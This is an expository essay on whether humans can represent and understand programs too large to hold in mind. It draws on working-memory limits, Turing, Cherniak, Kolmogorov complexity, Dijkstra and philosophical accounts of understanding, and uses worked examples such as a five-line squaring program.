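# Can a person understand a program too complex to hold in mind? Representing and understanding large computations

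## Programs, steps and behaviour: what the question asks

A computer program is a finite set of exact instructions that determines each step of a process. The definition does not require a machine. Before electronic computers existed, a "computer" was a person who calculated for a living. The mathematician Alan Turing introduced the machines in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) by describing that person's job. In his description, the human computer has a book of rules and as much paper as he needs, and he may not depart from the rules in any detail.

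A patient schoolchild could carry out almost any single step of such a program, but people can carry out or even write a program without understanding its overall behaviour. The question is whether a human mind can represent such a program, notice what it does as a whole, and understand why it does it. Psychologists who measure memory, theorists of computation and philosophers who study understanding can each answer part of this question.

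### A program of five lines

The following program works on three boxes, N, T and D, each holding one number. To start it, someone writes a positive whole number in box N.

1. Write 0 in box T and 1 in box D.
2. Add the number in D to the number in T.
3. Add 2 to the number in D.
4. Take 1 away from the number in N.
5. If N holds 0, read out T and stop. Otherwise go back to line 2.

If box N starts with 5, the number in T goes from 0 to 1, then to 4, 9, 16 and 25. By then N has fallen to 0, and the answer is 25. Applying a line to the boxes once is a local step, meaning one use of a rule on a small part of the process. Anyone can check a local step without knowing the rest. For example, a person can confirm that 9 and 7 make 16 without knowing where the 9 came from. The global behaviour is what the whole run does, or how the outputs depend on the inputs across all runs. Here the output is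 always the square of the input, although no line contains an instruction to square or multiply.

A program has two sizes, which can differ greatly. One is its description length, the number of bits needed to write it down, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. The five lines have about 190 characters, or about 1,500 bits at the usual eight bits per character. In a terser notation, the whole program would take only about 250 bits. Turing's sample instruction, which adds the number in one storage position to the number in another, takes ten decimal digits, and seven or eight instructions of that length would be enough.

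Running time is the number of local steps the program takes on a given input. The clerk carries out line 1 once and the other four lines once per round, so the count is 4N + 1, which is 21 steps for an input of 5 and 4,000,001 for an input of a million. At one step a second, the second run would take a clerk 46 days without sleep, though the program's text is the same length for both inputs. Line 5 makes this possible by sending the clerk back to lines already used. Turing thought instructions of this type very important, and compared them to a notice that a mother pins up once in the hall, instead of asking her son afresh each morning to call at the cobbler's.

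### How much one person can hold and take in

Whether a program is too big for a person depends on cognitive capacity, meaning how much one person can store, keep in mind at once and work through in a lifetime. Psychologists have studied the second of these most closely and call it working memory. Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, put the span of immediate memory at about seven items. His account of what counts as an item has held up better than the number. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people who can recall seven decimal digits (about 23 bits) should recall only two or three random English words (roughly 10 bits each). In the experiments Miller reports, people recalled about five words, but only about nine binary digits (one bit each). The limit therefore applies to the number of units, which he called chunks, and practice can fit more information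 into each chunk. A learner of Morse code first hears separate dots and dashes, then letters, and later whole words.

Miller suspected that the sevens he kept finding were a coincidence. Cowan (2001), in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*, reviewed results from conditions that stop people from regrouping the material and estimated a capacity of three to five chunks, with an average of about four. In the latest statement of that view, *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) put the capacity at three or four. Other laboratories still report six or more. Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024), in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, compared a task used by researchers who favour four items with one used by those who favour seven, and the estimates differed by only one unit. They suggest that remembering what to do with the items takes up the missing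 unit. Span also depends on the material. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* cites spans of around eight for digits, close to six for concrete words and less than two for drawings of shaded cubes.

The five-line program barely fits within the limit of about four chunks. Running it mentally requires keeping track of three numbers and the current line, and the numbers soon become too large to hold as one chunk each. Writing them down with pencil and paper solves this. The limit therefore does not stop anyone from executing a long program, but it restricts how much of the program a person can consider at once.

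The other figure that matters is the rate of intake. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, surveyed measurements from typing, card memorising, video games and laboratory tasks, and concluded that people handle information at about 10 bits per second. The figure covers only differences that matter to the task. In the typing example of *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), pressing a different key counts, while pressing the same key harder does not. Individual activities scatter around the average:

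| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising random binary digits (record holder) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards (record holder) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

A person who took in about 10 bits per second for a hundred years without sleep would receive about 3×10<sup>10</sup> bits, which Zheng and Meister point out is less than 4 gigabytes. Real people take in much less. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) uses two books a week for 70 years as a reasonable bound on reading, which comes to 7,280 books.

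In a comment summarised by *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski object that the figure of 10 bits appears to hold for deliberate cognition but leaves out the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a human being's information. Their objection matters little here, since reading a program is a highly deliberate activity. Sauerbrei himself called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025).

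Writing a program is much slower than reading one. Turing estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day (binary digits, judging by his surrounding arithmetic). At 10 bits per second, a reader could read that in under two minutes.

### Too long to read, too long to run, too irregular to sum up

The text of a program may be too long to hold in mind. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak (1988) asks what follows when a program's text gets large, though his main interest is the program, if there is one, of the human mind. One of his examples is the missile-shield software that the United States planned in the 1980s, which was estimated at up to ten million lines. At 50 bits per line, which is a guess and probably a low one, someone working at the record holder's five bits per second would need nearly ten years of eight-hour days to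 memorise the whole program.

That is less than a lifetime, so the rate of intake alone does not rule out taking in such a text, though the need to keep it all in memory may. The number of chunks a person can keep in view at once is a tighter limit, because the faults that matter in large software lie in the relations between distant parts. Cherniak notes that checking the grammar of each line is routine and takes little effort. Proving that the whole program does what its designers want is harder. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from an advisory panel on the missile project, remarked that every program for which he had seen such a proof was well under 500 lines long.

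A program's run can be too long to follow even when its text is short. For example, a program can test whether a set of statements can all be true together by trying every combination of true and false. Each independent statement doubles the number of combinations, so ten statements give 1,024. Cherniak imagines a computer that checks one combination in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had started at the big bang, it would still not have finished checking 138 statements, which have about 3.5×10<sup>41</sup> combinations. No person or machine will ever follow that run to its end, but anyone who understands the rule knows what the program does and why its answer would be right. The same is true of the five-line program. With a trillion in box N, it would take a clerk more than 120,000 years to run, but someone who knows that it squares numbers can write down the answer at once.

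In both cases the reader can rely on a short summary, but some programs do not have one. An example is a program that reads out the cards of a well-shuffled pack in order. There are about 2<sup>226</sup> possible orders, so it takes some 226 bits to single one out, and for nearly all of them no description is much shorter than the list itself. A person can still memorise a pack of cards, and a record holder did it in under 13 seconds, but nobody could memorise ten million arbitrary entries, and no summary could take the place of the list. Large software can resemble such a list. Cherniak uses the engineers' word "kludge" for a patchwork of special-purpose rules. He compares the difference between a regular structure and a hodgepodge to that between geometry, where the theorems follow from a few axioms, and geography, where facts such as the shape of a coastline cannot be derived in this way.

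Length is easy to mistake for irregularity. A printed table of the squares of all numbers up to a million would fill thousands of pages, and a reader who did not know about squares might not see that it follows a simple rule. A five-line program can replace the whole table. A program that seems hopelessly long may have no shorter equivalent, or it may have one that nobody has found.

### Representing, executing, noticing and understanding

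Representing a program means having a mental or external stand-in that accurately specifies the program or some of its properties. Executing it means carrying out the individual steps in order, whether or not one knows what they are for. Noticing something about it means becoming aware that the process as a whole has a certain property. Understanding it means grasping why it behaves as it does, and philosophers disagree about what that takes.

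The five-line program is enough to distinguish these. Someone who memorises the lines in a language he does not speak can recite them, and so represents the program, but he cannot execute it. A clerk who can add and subtract, and who finds 12 in box N, will carry out 49 steps and read out 144 from box T, but he may not notice that 144 is the square of 12. A colleague who lists her results sees 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and recognises the squares. She has noticed the global behaviour from five cases, but she may still not know why it holds or whether the next case will fit.

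Arranging pebbles in squares shows why the pattern holds. Nine pebbles make a three-by-three square. Enlarging it to four by four takes a border of seven pebbles, with three along each of two sides and one in the corner. The next border takes nine, and the one after that eleven. Box T holds the number of pebbles already laid and box D holds the size of the next border, so every round completes a larger square, and the pattern must hold for every N. The colleague with her column did not know this reason, and would not have known it even after checking a thousand cases.

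People do not all reach the four achievements in the same order. A mathematician may read the lines and see the borders without running anything, and a clerk can execute the program without ever having the whole of it in his head if someone else reads out the instructions one at a time. Having the program does not mean knowing everything that follows from it. Turing thought people believe machines can never surprise anyone because they assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. He thought philosophers and mathematicians were particularly apt to make this assumption, which he considered false, though very useful in many circumstances.

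### Two remarks of Turing's

Two passages in the same 1950 paper describe people who have a working device but lack some of these achievements. The earlier one comes where Turing is deciding what should count as a machine. He wanted to allow for the possibility that engineers might build a machine that works but be unable to describe satisfactorily how it operates, "because they have applied a method which is largely experimental". He gave no example, but such engineers could run the machine and see that it succeeds without being able to explain why. Turing then found it hard to allow every technique without also counting human beings born in the usual way as machines, so he restricted the discussion to digital computers. Cherniak cites the sentence about experimental methods as an early glimpse of the trouble with software too large to verify.

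The later remark concerns a program Turing had written himself. He was answering the argument that people cannot be machines because nobody has found a complete set of laws for their behaviour. He replied that if such laws could always be discovered, then watching a digital computer for a reasonable time, "say a thousand years", should reveal enough to predict what it would do. On the computer at Manchester he had set up a program that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number.

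Turing posed this as a challenge and did not report anyone trying it, but a rough calculation supports him. There are about 10<sup>16</sup> sixteen-figure numbers. At two seconds per reply, a thousand years of questions would cover fewer than two in every million, so an observer could succeed only by finding a pattern. Five or six replies from the squaring program are enough to reveal its pattern. Both programs are short, so the length of the text cannot explain the difference.

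Turing's observer, however, has only the replies. If the same person had the written program, a stack of paper and enough time, he could work out the answer for any number by following the instructions. He might do so for years without noticing any regularity in the answers or knowing why one number led to another.

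## What it takes to represent a program

Turing's observer needed the written program to get any further, and a copy in his memory would have served him as well as one on paper. People speak of representing a program in both cases, and also when nobody has the text. The phrase has at least four different meanings, and limits on cognitive capacity affect what each describes very differently.

The least demanding way to represent a program is to refer to it. The phrase "the program on this disk" picks out exactly one program, however long, and people can use the phrase correctly without knowing a line of the program's text. Such a reference hardly counts as a stand-in for the program, though, because it depends entirely on the disk. If someone wipes the disk, nobody can recover the program from the phrase.

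Someone who stores the text of a program can reproduce it symbol by symbol, from memory or from a copy, even after the disk that held it is gone. Holding the program in view takes more, because one must have all the parts in mind at once and be able to compare any part with any other. An actor who knows a play by heart has stored the text, but he recalls it a line at a time and cannot keep all five acts in mind together.

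A person may also have a true description of what the program does, such as "it squares the number in box N". The same description fits countless other programs that square numbers in different ways, so it does not determine the program's text. A true description can also give only one property of the squaring program, such as "it never reads out a negative number".

A person can use a short name to refer to a program of any length, but can keep only three to five chunks in mind, which is too few to hold a long program in view. Programmers partly get around this limit by giving a long routine a name, such as "sort the list", and treating the name as one chunk. They then have only the name in view and are just referring to the hundred lines behind it. The name will not show a fault that arises from the way one of those lines affects a line elsewhere. A computer can search the text and display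 two distant lines side by side, which helps a reader choose what to consider together, but she can still consider only a few things at a time.

Paper and computers help most with storage. A program text too long to memorise in a lifetime may fit on a pocket-sized disk. A person's limited capacity rules out having a true description of the program's behaviour only if no short description exists or nobody can find one.

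### Reading a trillion numbers

A person can refer to a program by remembering far less information than a disk needs to store it. Mistral Large 4, a recent language model, is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which its makers set by training it on examples. It has about 1.05 trillion of them, according to *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), an article on the Polish technology site Spider's Web. Mistral, the French company that makes the model, lists it as open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the parameters. To refer to the model, a person needs only its name, which has 15 characters, or 120 bits.

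Memorizing the list of parameters would take far longer than a lifetime. At an assumed 16 bits per parameter, a common format, the list comes to 1.68×10<sup>13</sup> bits. A person who took in 10 bits per second without sleeping would need about 53,000 years just to read it, before working out any answers by hand.

Both assumptions can change. The official download uses only 8 bits per parameter, and Spider's Web lists smaller versions of 610 and 298 gigabytes. The rate of intake depends on the activity, so the table gives the reading time in years for each version at three of the rates Zheng and Meister collected.

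| Version | 4.9 bits/s (memorising binary digits) | 10 bits/s (overall average) | 45 bits/s (fastest reading of English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter (assumed) | 109,000 | 53,000 | 12,000 |
| Official download, 8 bits per parameter | 54,000 | 27,000 | 5,900 |
| 610 gigabytes | 32,000 | 15,000 | 3,400 |
| 298 gigabytes | 15,000 | 7,600 | 1,700 |

The slowest rate is probably the best guide, because a list of parameters lacks the predictability that makes English easy to take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that English carries only about one bit per letter, and they note that expert typists slow down sharply when typing random characters. Even the slowest rate comes from a record holder who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, and nobody has kept that up for a year.

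A photographic memory would not be enough either. Zheng and Meister find the evidence for photographic memory weak, since people who had it should win every memory contest. In the most striking case they discuss, a person reportedly combined two patterns of random dots, seen on different days, into a single picture with depth. That would have required about 100 bits per second. They doubt the report because no later reports supported it. Even at that rate, memorizing the 16-bit list would take more than 5,000 years.

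The brain may well have enough storage space. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* describes an upper bound on its capacity of about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses (the junctions between nerve cells) times about 5 bits each, which is some 30 times the size of the 16-bit list. This bound is generous because it assumes every synapse is free to hold arbitrary data. Still, the rate at which the brain can take in information is a far tighter limit than its storage space.

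The list is easy to store outside the head. Cherniak estimates that a million bits fill about 60 typed pages, so the list would fill about a billion pages, or more than three million 300-page volumes. He puts the Library of Congress at 80 million volumes. According to Spider's Web, engineers have run the model, presumably in one of its smaller versions, on a single Apple computer with 512 gigabytes of memory.

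### Why most long texts have no short equivalent

Engineers make the smaller versions by rounding the parameters more coarsely, so each is a slightly different program that may give different answers. Requiring a shorter text to do exactly what the longer one does is stricter. A simple counting argument shows that nearly all texts cannot be shortened this way.

There are 2<sup>n</sup> different texts of n bits, because each bit can be 0 or 1. Take any system of abbreviation in which each abbreviation expands into one text only. To save more than k bits, an abbreviation must have at most n − k − 1 bits. Counting the empty one, the number of abbreviations that short is

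1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2<sup>n−k−1</sup> = 2<sup>n−k</sup> − 1.

So fewer than 2<sup>n−k</sup> of the 2<sup>n</sup> texts can have such an abbreviation, which is fewer than one in 2<sup>k</sup>.

For k = 20, 2<sup>k</sup> is 1,048,576, so fewer than one text in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, or two and a half characters. If a million coin tosses were used to produce a text as long as a short book, the odds would be more than a million to one against any given system shortening it by even three characters. The result doesn't depend on the length n, so longer texts do no better. Ordinary compression software works because the files people keep, such as letters and photographs, are full of repetition and are among the rare exceptions.

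Applied to programs, this argument has to count behaviours rather than texts, because two programs with different texts can behave in the same way. For example, anyone can pad the squaring program with a thousand lines that never run, but the padded program still has a very short equivalent. Consider programs that take any five characters and answer yes or no. Five characters are 40 bits, so there are 2<sup>40</sup> possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, and a complete behaviour is a list of one answer per input, at one bit each. Every program has only one behaviour, so by the same argument, fewer than one behaviour in a million has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the list. Almost all of these behaviours therefore need a program of more than a trillion bits, about 35 times what a person could take in over a hundred years.

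Nobody writes programs like that, since the programmer would in effect have to write out all the answers. The argument concerns behaviours picked at random, whereas people choose a program's behaviour for a purpose. It proves that enormous numbers of programs have no short equivalent, but it cannot show whether a particular written or trained program is one of them.

### Proving that no shorter text exists

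In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at a measure of how much a text can be compressed. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it and stops. Changing the programming language adds at most a fixed number of bits, the same for every text, because a program in one language can begin with an interpreter for another. The table of squares up to a million has a low complexity, because a few lines of code can print it. No text has a complexity much greater than its length, because a program can quote the text and print it. Mathematicians call a text incompressible if its complexity is close to its length.

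Kolmogorov complexity does not include running time. A long text has low complexity if a short program prints it, even if the program would take longer than the age of the universe to finish. Such a program is easy to store, but there is no practical way to recover the text from it.

Running a short program that outputs a text is enough to show that the text has low complexity. Showing that a text has high complexity is much harder, and in the early 1970s Chaitin proved that it is impossible beyond a certain point. His theorem concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules whose proofs a machine can check. Each such system that proves only truths has a bound, and it cannot prove that the complexity of any particular text exceeds that bound.

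The argument uses a program that generates every proof in the system, shortest first, until it finds one that ends "the complexity of text x is greater than 11,000 bits". It then prints x and stops. Suppose that the axioms, the rules and the search instructions take up 10,000 bits. The number 11,000 takes another 14, so the whole program has 10,014 bits. If the search succeeded, this 10,014-bit program would print a text that, according to the proof it found, no program of 11,000 bits or fewer can print, so the system would have proved something false. Since the system proves only truths, the search never succeeds, and the system contains no such proof for any text.

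But the counting argument shows that nearly all texts of 12,000 bits have a complexity greater than 11,000. The system can prove that many such texts exist, but it can't prove that any particular text is one of them. Adding axioms may raise the bound on the complexity it can prove, but there will always be a bound.

A person faced with a long program that has no visible pattern may look for a shorter equivalent and find none. If the program is long enough, he cannot prove within his formal system that no shorter equivalent exists. This limit is closely related to the undecidable problems of computation theory. If he looks only for shorter programs that finish within a set number of steps, he could in principle try them all.

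### Can a brain contain a description of itself?

According to a popular argument, no brain could store a complete description of itself. The description would have to cover every part of the brain, including the parts that store the description, and then the description of those parts, and so on without end. It would also take at least one part to describe each part, so the description would fill the whole brain and leave no room for anything else.

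Whether a description has to cover every part depends on its level. To make an estimate, Cherniak supposes that a mind has up to ten million elements, such as words, memories and skills, and that each takes up about a million synapses holding one bit apiece. He notes that 24 bits are enough to give every element its own number. A diagram linking each element to a hundred others would then need 2.4×10<sup>10</sup> bits, about a quarter of one per cent of the space the elements occupy. The diagram would leave out what the elements contain, but it would accurately describe the mind's layout and fit easily in the mind.

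Brains already contain another kind of description, the genetic blueprint for growing a human brain. Nearly every brain cell carries a copy. Cherniak points out that this blueprint has to fit into the fewer than three billion units of human DNA, and he estimates its length at 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages. It doesn't record anything the person has learned.

The endless regress is a mistake, and programs that print their own text prove it. The trick works in English too:

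Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following words twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who obeys this sentence writes an exact copy of it. The words in quotation marks do not have to contain a copy of themselves, because the writer uses them twice, once plain and once in quotation marks. Programmers have written self-printing programs in many languages. In 1938, the logician Stephen Kleene published a more general theorem: for anything a program can do with the text of a program, some program does it with its own text. For example, a program can count its own characters or look for its own longest line.

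The claim about space is partly right. In the English example, the quotation needs to make up only about half of the sentence because the other half repeats it. But if the contents of an n-bit memory are incompressible, their complexity is about n. If m of those bits held a complete description of the whole memory, a fixed decoding program of c bits could reconstruct all n bits from it. The complexity of the contents would then be at most about m + c, so m must be at least about n − c. When n is much larger than c, the description would take up nearly the entire memory.

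Whether this limit applies to brains depends on how irregular their contents are. Cherniak suspects they would not compress well, because people's beliefs vary hugely and he sees little hope of deriving concepts such as "telephone" or "bachelor" from regularities in the brain's anatomy. By Chaitin's theorem, no one could prove that a particular brain's contents resist compression if the complexity in question were above the bound. The limit also applies only to what a person's memory holds by itself, so she could keep the full account on a disk and look up any part she wanted.

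### Cherniak's program of the mind

Cherniak argued against the possibility of fully understanding the mind without relying on self-description. He asked what would follow if a large part of the mind really were a program, and he began by estimating the size of that program's text.

He allowed 50,000 entries for an adult's spoken vocabulary, about as many as in a college dictionary, and another 50,000 for a supposed inner language of thought. He gave general knowledge 100,000 entries, as many as the two vocabularies combined, and goals another 100,000. For memories of events, he supposed that a person learns something new every minute, or about 36 million things in a 70-year life. He subtracted a third for sleep and nine-tenths of the rest for forgetting, which left more than two million memories. He then allowed 200,000 visual patterns, a number he thought possible for a chess player who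 reads Chinese, another 200,000 patterns for the other senses combined, and 200,000 entries for movement skills. The total is about three million elements, and he worked with a range of one to ten million.

He compared this with the ten million lines of the missile-shield software and concluded that the mind's program must be at least a hundred times larger. That ratio depends on the length of each element. Elsewhere in the article he uses a figure of 100 statements per element. At that length, ten million elements would make a billion statements, a hundred times the missile software, but his own total of three million elements would make 300 million, only 30 times as many.

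What Cherniak counted is also questionable. Memories of events make up about two-thirds of his total, and a long list of separate memories looks more like stored data than like instructions. He says that a storage disk is easy to test, however large, because one can sample its parts more or less independently. He would answer that memories are not independent in this way. People draw conclusions from them and revise one belief in light of another, so an error in one place can spread to many others.

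Cherniak argues that this interdependence is part of why nobody could verify such a program. Verifying it means establishing that it always gives an output, that the output is right, and that it does not take too long. The first obstacle is size. Cherniak cites studies that found about one fault in every 100 statements even after proper testing, and corrections were more likely to contain errors than the original code. At that rate, a billion statements would contain ten million faults. A mathematical proof of correctness would avoid testing, but the proof for a program this large would be unmanageably long. Breaking the proof into simple steps does not help much, because people make mistakes when they check a long series of them.

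Branching makes it worse, because the number of routes a program can take from one state to another multiplies with every choice along the way. Cherniak's imaginary computer shows how quickly exhaustive checking fails. It makes about 3×10<sup>23</sup> checks a second, yet it could not get through 138 statements. Cherniak took the universe to be 20 billion years old, which allows nearly 2×10<sup>41</sup> checks, just enough for the 1.7×10<sup>41</sup> true-or-false combinations of 137 statements. With the present estimate of about 13.8 billion years, even 137 are too many. A machine a thousand times faster would manage only ten more statements. A program with a few hundred independent yes-or-no choices has far more routes through it than any such machine could try.

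Cherniak expected a patchwork of special rules to govern the mind. Each rule would need its own check, whereas with a few general principles, one proof could cover many cases at once. He also expected many of the rules to be fast but only roughly right, since perfect logic takes too long. The test of such rules is whether they work well enough in the cases that matter. Sampling cases, which seems the natural method, requires knowing which cases matter and how often they come up, and that depends on the whole range of human needs and purposes.

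Cherniak imagines Martians giving humanity the correct program of the human mind. People could store the text, run it, and refer to it as "the Martian program", but they couldn't establish that it was the right one. Even with the whole text, they would have no way to confirm a description of what it does.

He limits the claim to very large programs with this unwieldy structure. Even for the mind, he thinks people should be able to learn some of the overall plan and to manage smaller parts where these separate cleanly. He also grants that a complete understanding of the program is possible in principle, but says the same is true of designing a bridge with quantum mechanics instead of classical mechanics, and he calls "so abstract a feasibility" cold comfort.

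Classical mechanics gives bridge engineers a description that is much shorter than a full physical account and accurate enough for their work. Psychologists had hoped to use the mind's program in the same way, to describe the brain without following every nerve cell. On Cherniak's figures this may not work, because a program of a billion statements is nearly as complex as a cortex of ten billion cells.

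## What understanding adds to representing

Nobody could try every route through a program with a few hundred yes-or-no choices. Programmers still write such programs, and often know what the programs do, because they don't think about the routes one at a time. In *On Understanding Programs*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra calculated how much work this saves.

Dijkstra wanted the effort needed to understand a program to grow no faster than in proportion to its length. He thought programmers had better admit defeat if the best they could manage was effort that grew with the square of the length. He measured effort in steps of reasoning. A reader who already knows what each of N statements does needs N steps to work out what they do in sequence. An either-or choice takes two steps, one for each case.

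Suppose a log records twenty trips of a lift, with 3 for a trip up three floors and −3 for a trip down three. A program sets a total to 0 and then makes one choice for each trip. If the entry is negative, the program subtracts it from the total, and otherwise adds it. Each choice can go two ways, so there are 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, routes through the program. Following one route takes 20 steps, and following them all takes 20 × 2<sup>20</sup> = 20,971,520 steps.

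The reader can instead first summarise each choice. Subtracting −3 and adding 3 both raise the total by 3, so whichever way the choice goes, it adds the number of floors travelled. Working this out takes two steps per choice, or 40 in all. Another 20 steps establish that the final total is the number of floors the lift has travelled, which makes 3N steps, or 60. At one step a second, this method takes a minute, compared with 243 days for following every route. A program with 300 such choices would need only 900 steps.

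A reader who had followed every route would have more than a million separate results, and would know that each combination of trips up and down gives the right total, but not why. The summary gives the reason, which is that a trip adds the same amount whether it goes up or down. That reason also applies to longer logs. A twenty-first trip adds three steps to the reasoning, while following every route would then take 44,040,192 steps.

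Dijkstra expected readers to object that following every route would be foolish, and he agreed. He argued that any attempt to improve on it leads back to the summaries. He wondered whether the example was deep or trivial, and submitted it for publication when he felt it was probably both.

His count leaves out the work of finding a summary, which is easy for the lift because no choice depends on an earlier one. If the tenth choice depended on which way the third had gone, a summary of the third would have to include the direction. The patchwork programs that worried Cherniak may have so many of these dependencies that the summaries become nearly as long as the code. Dijkstra advised writing only programs whose structure allows short summaries, but this doesn't help someone who has to read an existing program.

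### Knowing an explanation

Philosophers disagree about what the reader with the summary has gained. A person can know that it is raining without knowing why, or what rain is made of. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), understanding usually involves seeing how things are connected and seems harder to acquire than knowledge. The main accounts differ on cases like that of a student who has memorised the five lines of the squaring program and can execute them, but has no idea what they are for.

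Knowing a correct explanation of something does not seem to be enough for understanding it, although one long-standing view holds that it is. On that view, the student fails to understand why the program produces squares because the five lines do not include an explanation. But he could memorise an explanation too, and recite "each round adds a border to a square of pebbles" without being able to say how many pebbles the next border needs.

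*Understanding Phenomena* (Kelp 2015) discusses this objection using the example of a student who has memorised why falling bodies accelerate equally whatever their mass. The philosopher Kareem Khalifa, who defends a version of the view, replies that understanding comes in degrees and that such a student has a little of it. For Khalifa, the ideal is to know a correct and good explanation, and people understand something better the closer they come to having the benefits of that knowledge.

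Khalifa's version also has to deal with cases in which people seem to understand without an explanation. The philosopher Peter Lipton uses Galileo's thought experiment in which someone ties a light weight to a heavy one. If heavier bodies fell faster, the light weight would hold the heavy one back, so the pair would fall more slowly than the heavy weight alone. But the pair is heavier than either weight, so it should also fall faster. Lipton argued that someone who follows this argument understands why speed of fall cannot depend on weight, although a contradiction does not directly explain what it does depend on. Khalifa can say that this person has some of the benefits of an explanation.

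Kelp thinks that Khalifa has chosen the wrong ideal. Suppose a student learns the correct explanation of falling from a teacher and then hears Aristotle's, which sounds equally plausible to her. When she learns Galileo's argument, she can reject Aristotle's explanation, and she understands falling better than before, even though the correct explanation she knows has not changed. Khalifa holds that a person knows an explanation only if she can rule out its rivals. Kelp answers that people often learn explanations by taking someone's word for them, and cannot rule out the rivals.

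Kelp's own ideal is complete and well-connected knowledge. He imagines a person who learns four facts about a strip of litmus paper:

- applying a sample turned the paper red;
- acids, and only acids, turn blue litmus paper red;
- the sample was an acid;
- the paper turned red because the sample was an acid.

She learned each of the four facts from a different informant in a different language and has not yet put them together, so she knows all four but understands very little. Her knowledge is well connected only if her beliefs rest on one another in the same way that the facts explain and support one another. The student with the five lines has a similar problem. He knows each line but not how the number in D relates to the square in T.

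For Kelp, the closer a person comes to this ideal, the better she understands. He leaves open how to measure closeness, which matters a great deal for long programs. His account does not settle, for example, whether a programmer who knows a tenth of the code line by line is closer to the ideal than one who knows what each of the main parts does but few of the details.

### Being able to use what one has stored

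Other philosophers connect understanding with what a person can do. Daniel Wilkenfeld argues in *Understanding as representation manipulability* (2013) that a person understands a thing if and only if she can make small changes to her mental representation of it that produce another useful representation of the same thing. The new representation is useful if it lets her draw good inferences about the thing or act on it effectively. Context determines which changes matter and how good the results have to be.

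Kelp notes that in practice she must at least be able to correct small errors or apply what she knows to new cases. Suppose a misprint changes line 3 of the squaring program from adding 2 to adding 1. Someone who thinks of the pebble borders can see that they will now contain 1, 2, 3 and 4 pebbles, so box T will hold 1, 3, 6 and 10. She may also see that these pebbles form triangles, and that the borders must grow by two to make squares. The student who memorised the lines can run the misprinted program and get the same numbers, but he doesn't know what line 3 should do.

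Wilkenfeld later saw that a person could seem to have this ability by relying on memory. Someone who has learned a proof by heart may correct a mistake in it by reciting a long stretch of the original, and the student could restore line 3 the same way. The 2013 account has no clear way to exclude such cases. Kelp adds that a representation can be easy to manipulate but baseless. He imagines a woman who invents a detailed story in which Indian elephants descend from pygmy elephants on the ocean floor. She can fix inconsistencies in it and work out its consequences. Even if the story happened to be true, inventing it would not have helped her understand how elephants evolved.

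In a later paper, *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld proposes that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. She needs a way to unpack the representation and some sense of which information is relevant. Wilkenfeld measures length by adding the length of a general rule to the length of the description of the particular facts that is still needed given the rule.

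He illustrates the idea with a fellow graduate student who memorised an entire proof about a system of logic to write faster in an exam. If the student had forgotten even a fairly trivial step in the middle, he would have been lost. A trained logician remembers the overall strategy and the rules of the system and rebuilds the rest. Similarly, someone who remembers only that each round of the squaring program adds the next border to a square can reconstruct its five lines in any notation. She can also give the answer for a very large number without running the program, which someone who had only memorised the lines could not do.

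Wilkenfeld argues that this account doesn't penalise people with good memories, because they can memorise something and also store a way to derive it. He knows the multiplication table by heart up to 12, for example, and can also derive it by repeated addition.

Programs create a more serious difficulty, because a program's text is already a compressed description of its outputs. The squaring program is very short, and anyone who can execute it can generate as many squares as they have time for. If all that matters is getting a lot of information from a short text, the student seems to understand the list of squares very well. Wilkenfeld can reply that only the kind of information that is useful in the context counts. A longer list of squares doesn't help someone who wants to know why the outputs are squares. This reply is reasonable, but it relies on context as much as on compression.

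His account implies that if a program has no short equivalent, nobody could understand the whole of it any better than by storing its text, since nothing much shorter would be enough to recover it. A person could still understand some of its properties, such as why it never outputs a negative number.

### Whether understanding has to be accurate

A person can also use a false account successfully. Søndergaard (2023), in *Understanding as Usability and Context-Sensitivity to Interests*, argues that only usefulness makes one person's understanding better than another's. A representation is more useful if it is easier to handle, leads to success more reliably and helps with more kinds of task. Its usefulness also depends on the interests of whoever is judging. Someone with a broken computer may say that a repair technician understands computers better than a software developer does, and say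 the opposite the next day when she needs an app.

Søndergaard does not count every success as understanding. A student who copies all his neighbour's answers may get full marks, but he would fail if he sat next to someone else. To understand, he would need a representation of his own that also worked in other circumstances. The student who memorised the squaring program has a perfectly accurate representation of it. He still has little understanding, because he can use the representation to find the output for any small number but for few other tasks.

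A woman could wrongly believe that the program looks up its answers in a stored table of squares and still predict every output correctly. But she would misjudge how long the program runs. She would expect an input of a million to take about as long as an input of 5, when it takes far longer. Søndergaard can use failures like this to explain why truth usually matters, because a truer account would be reliable for more tasks.

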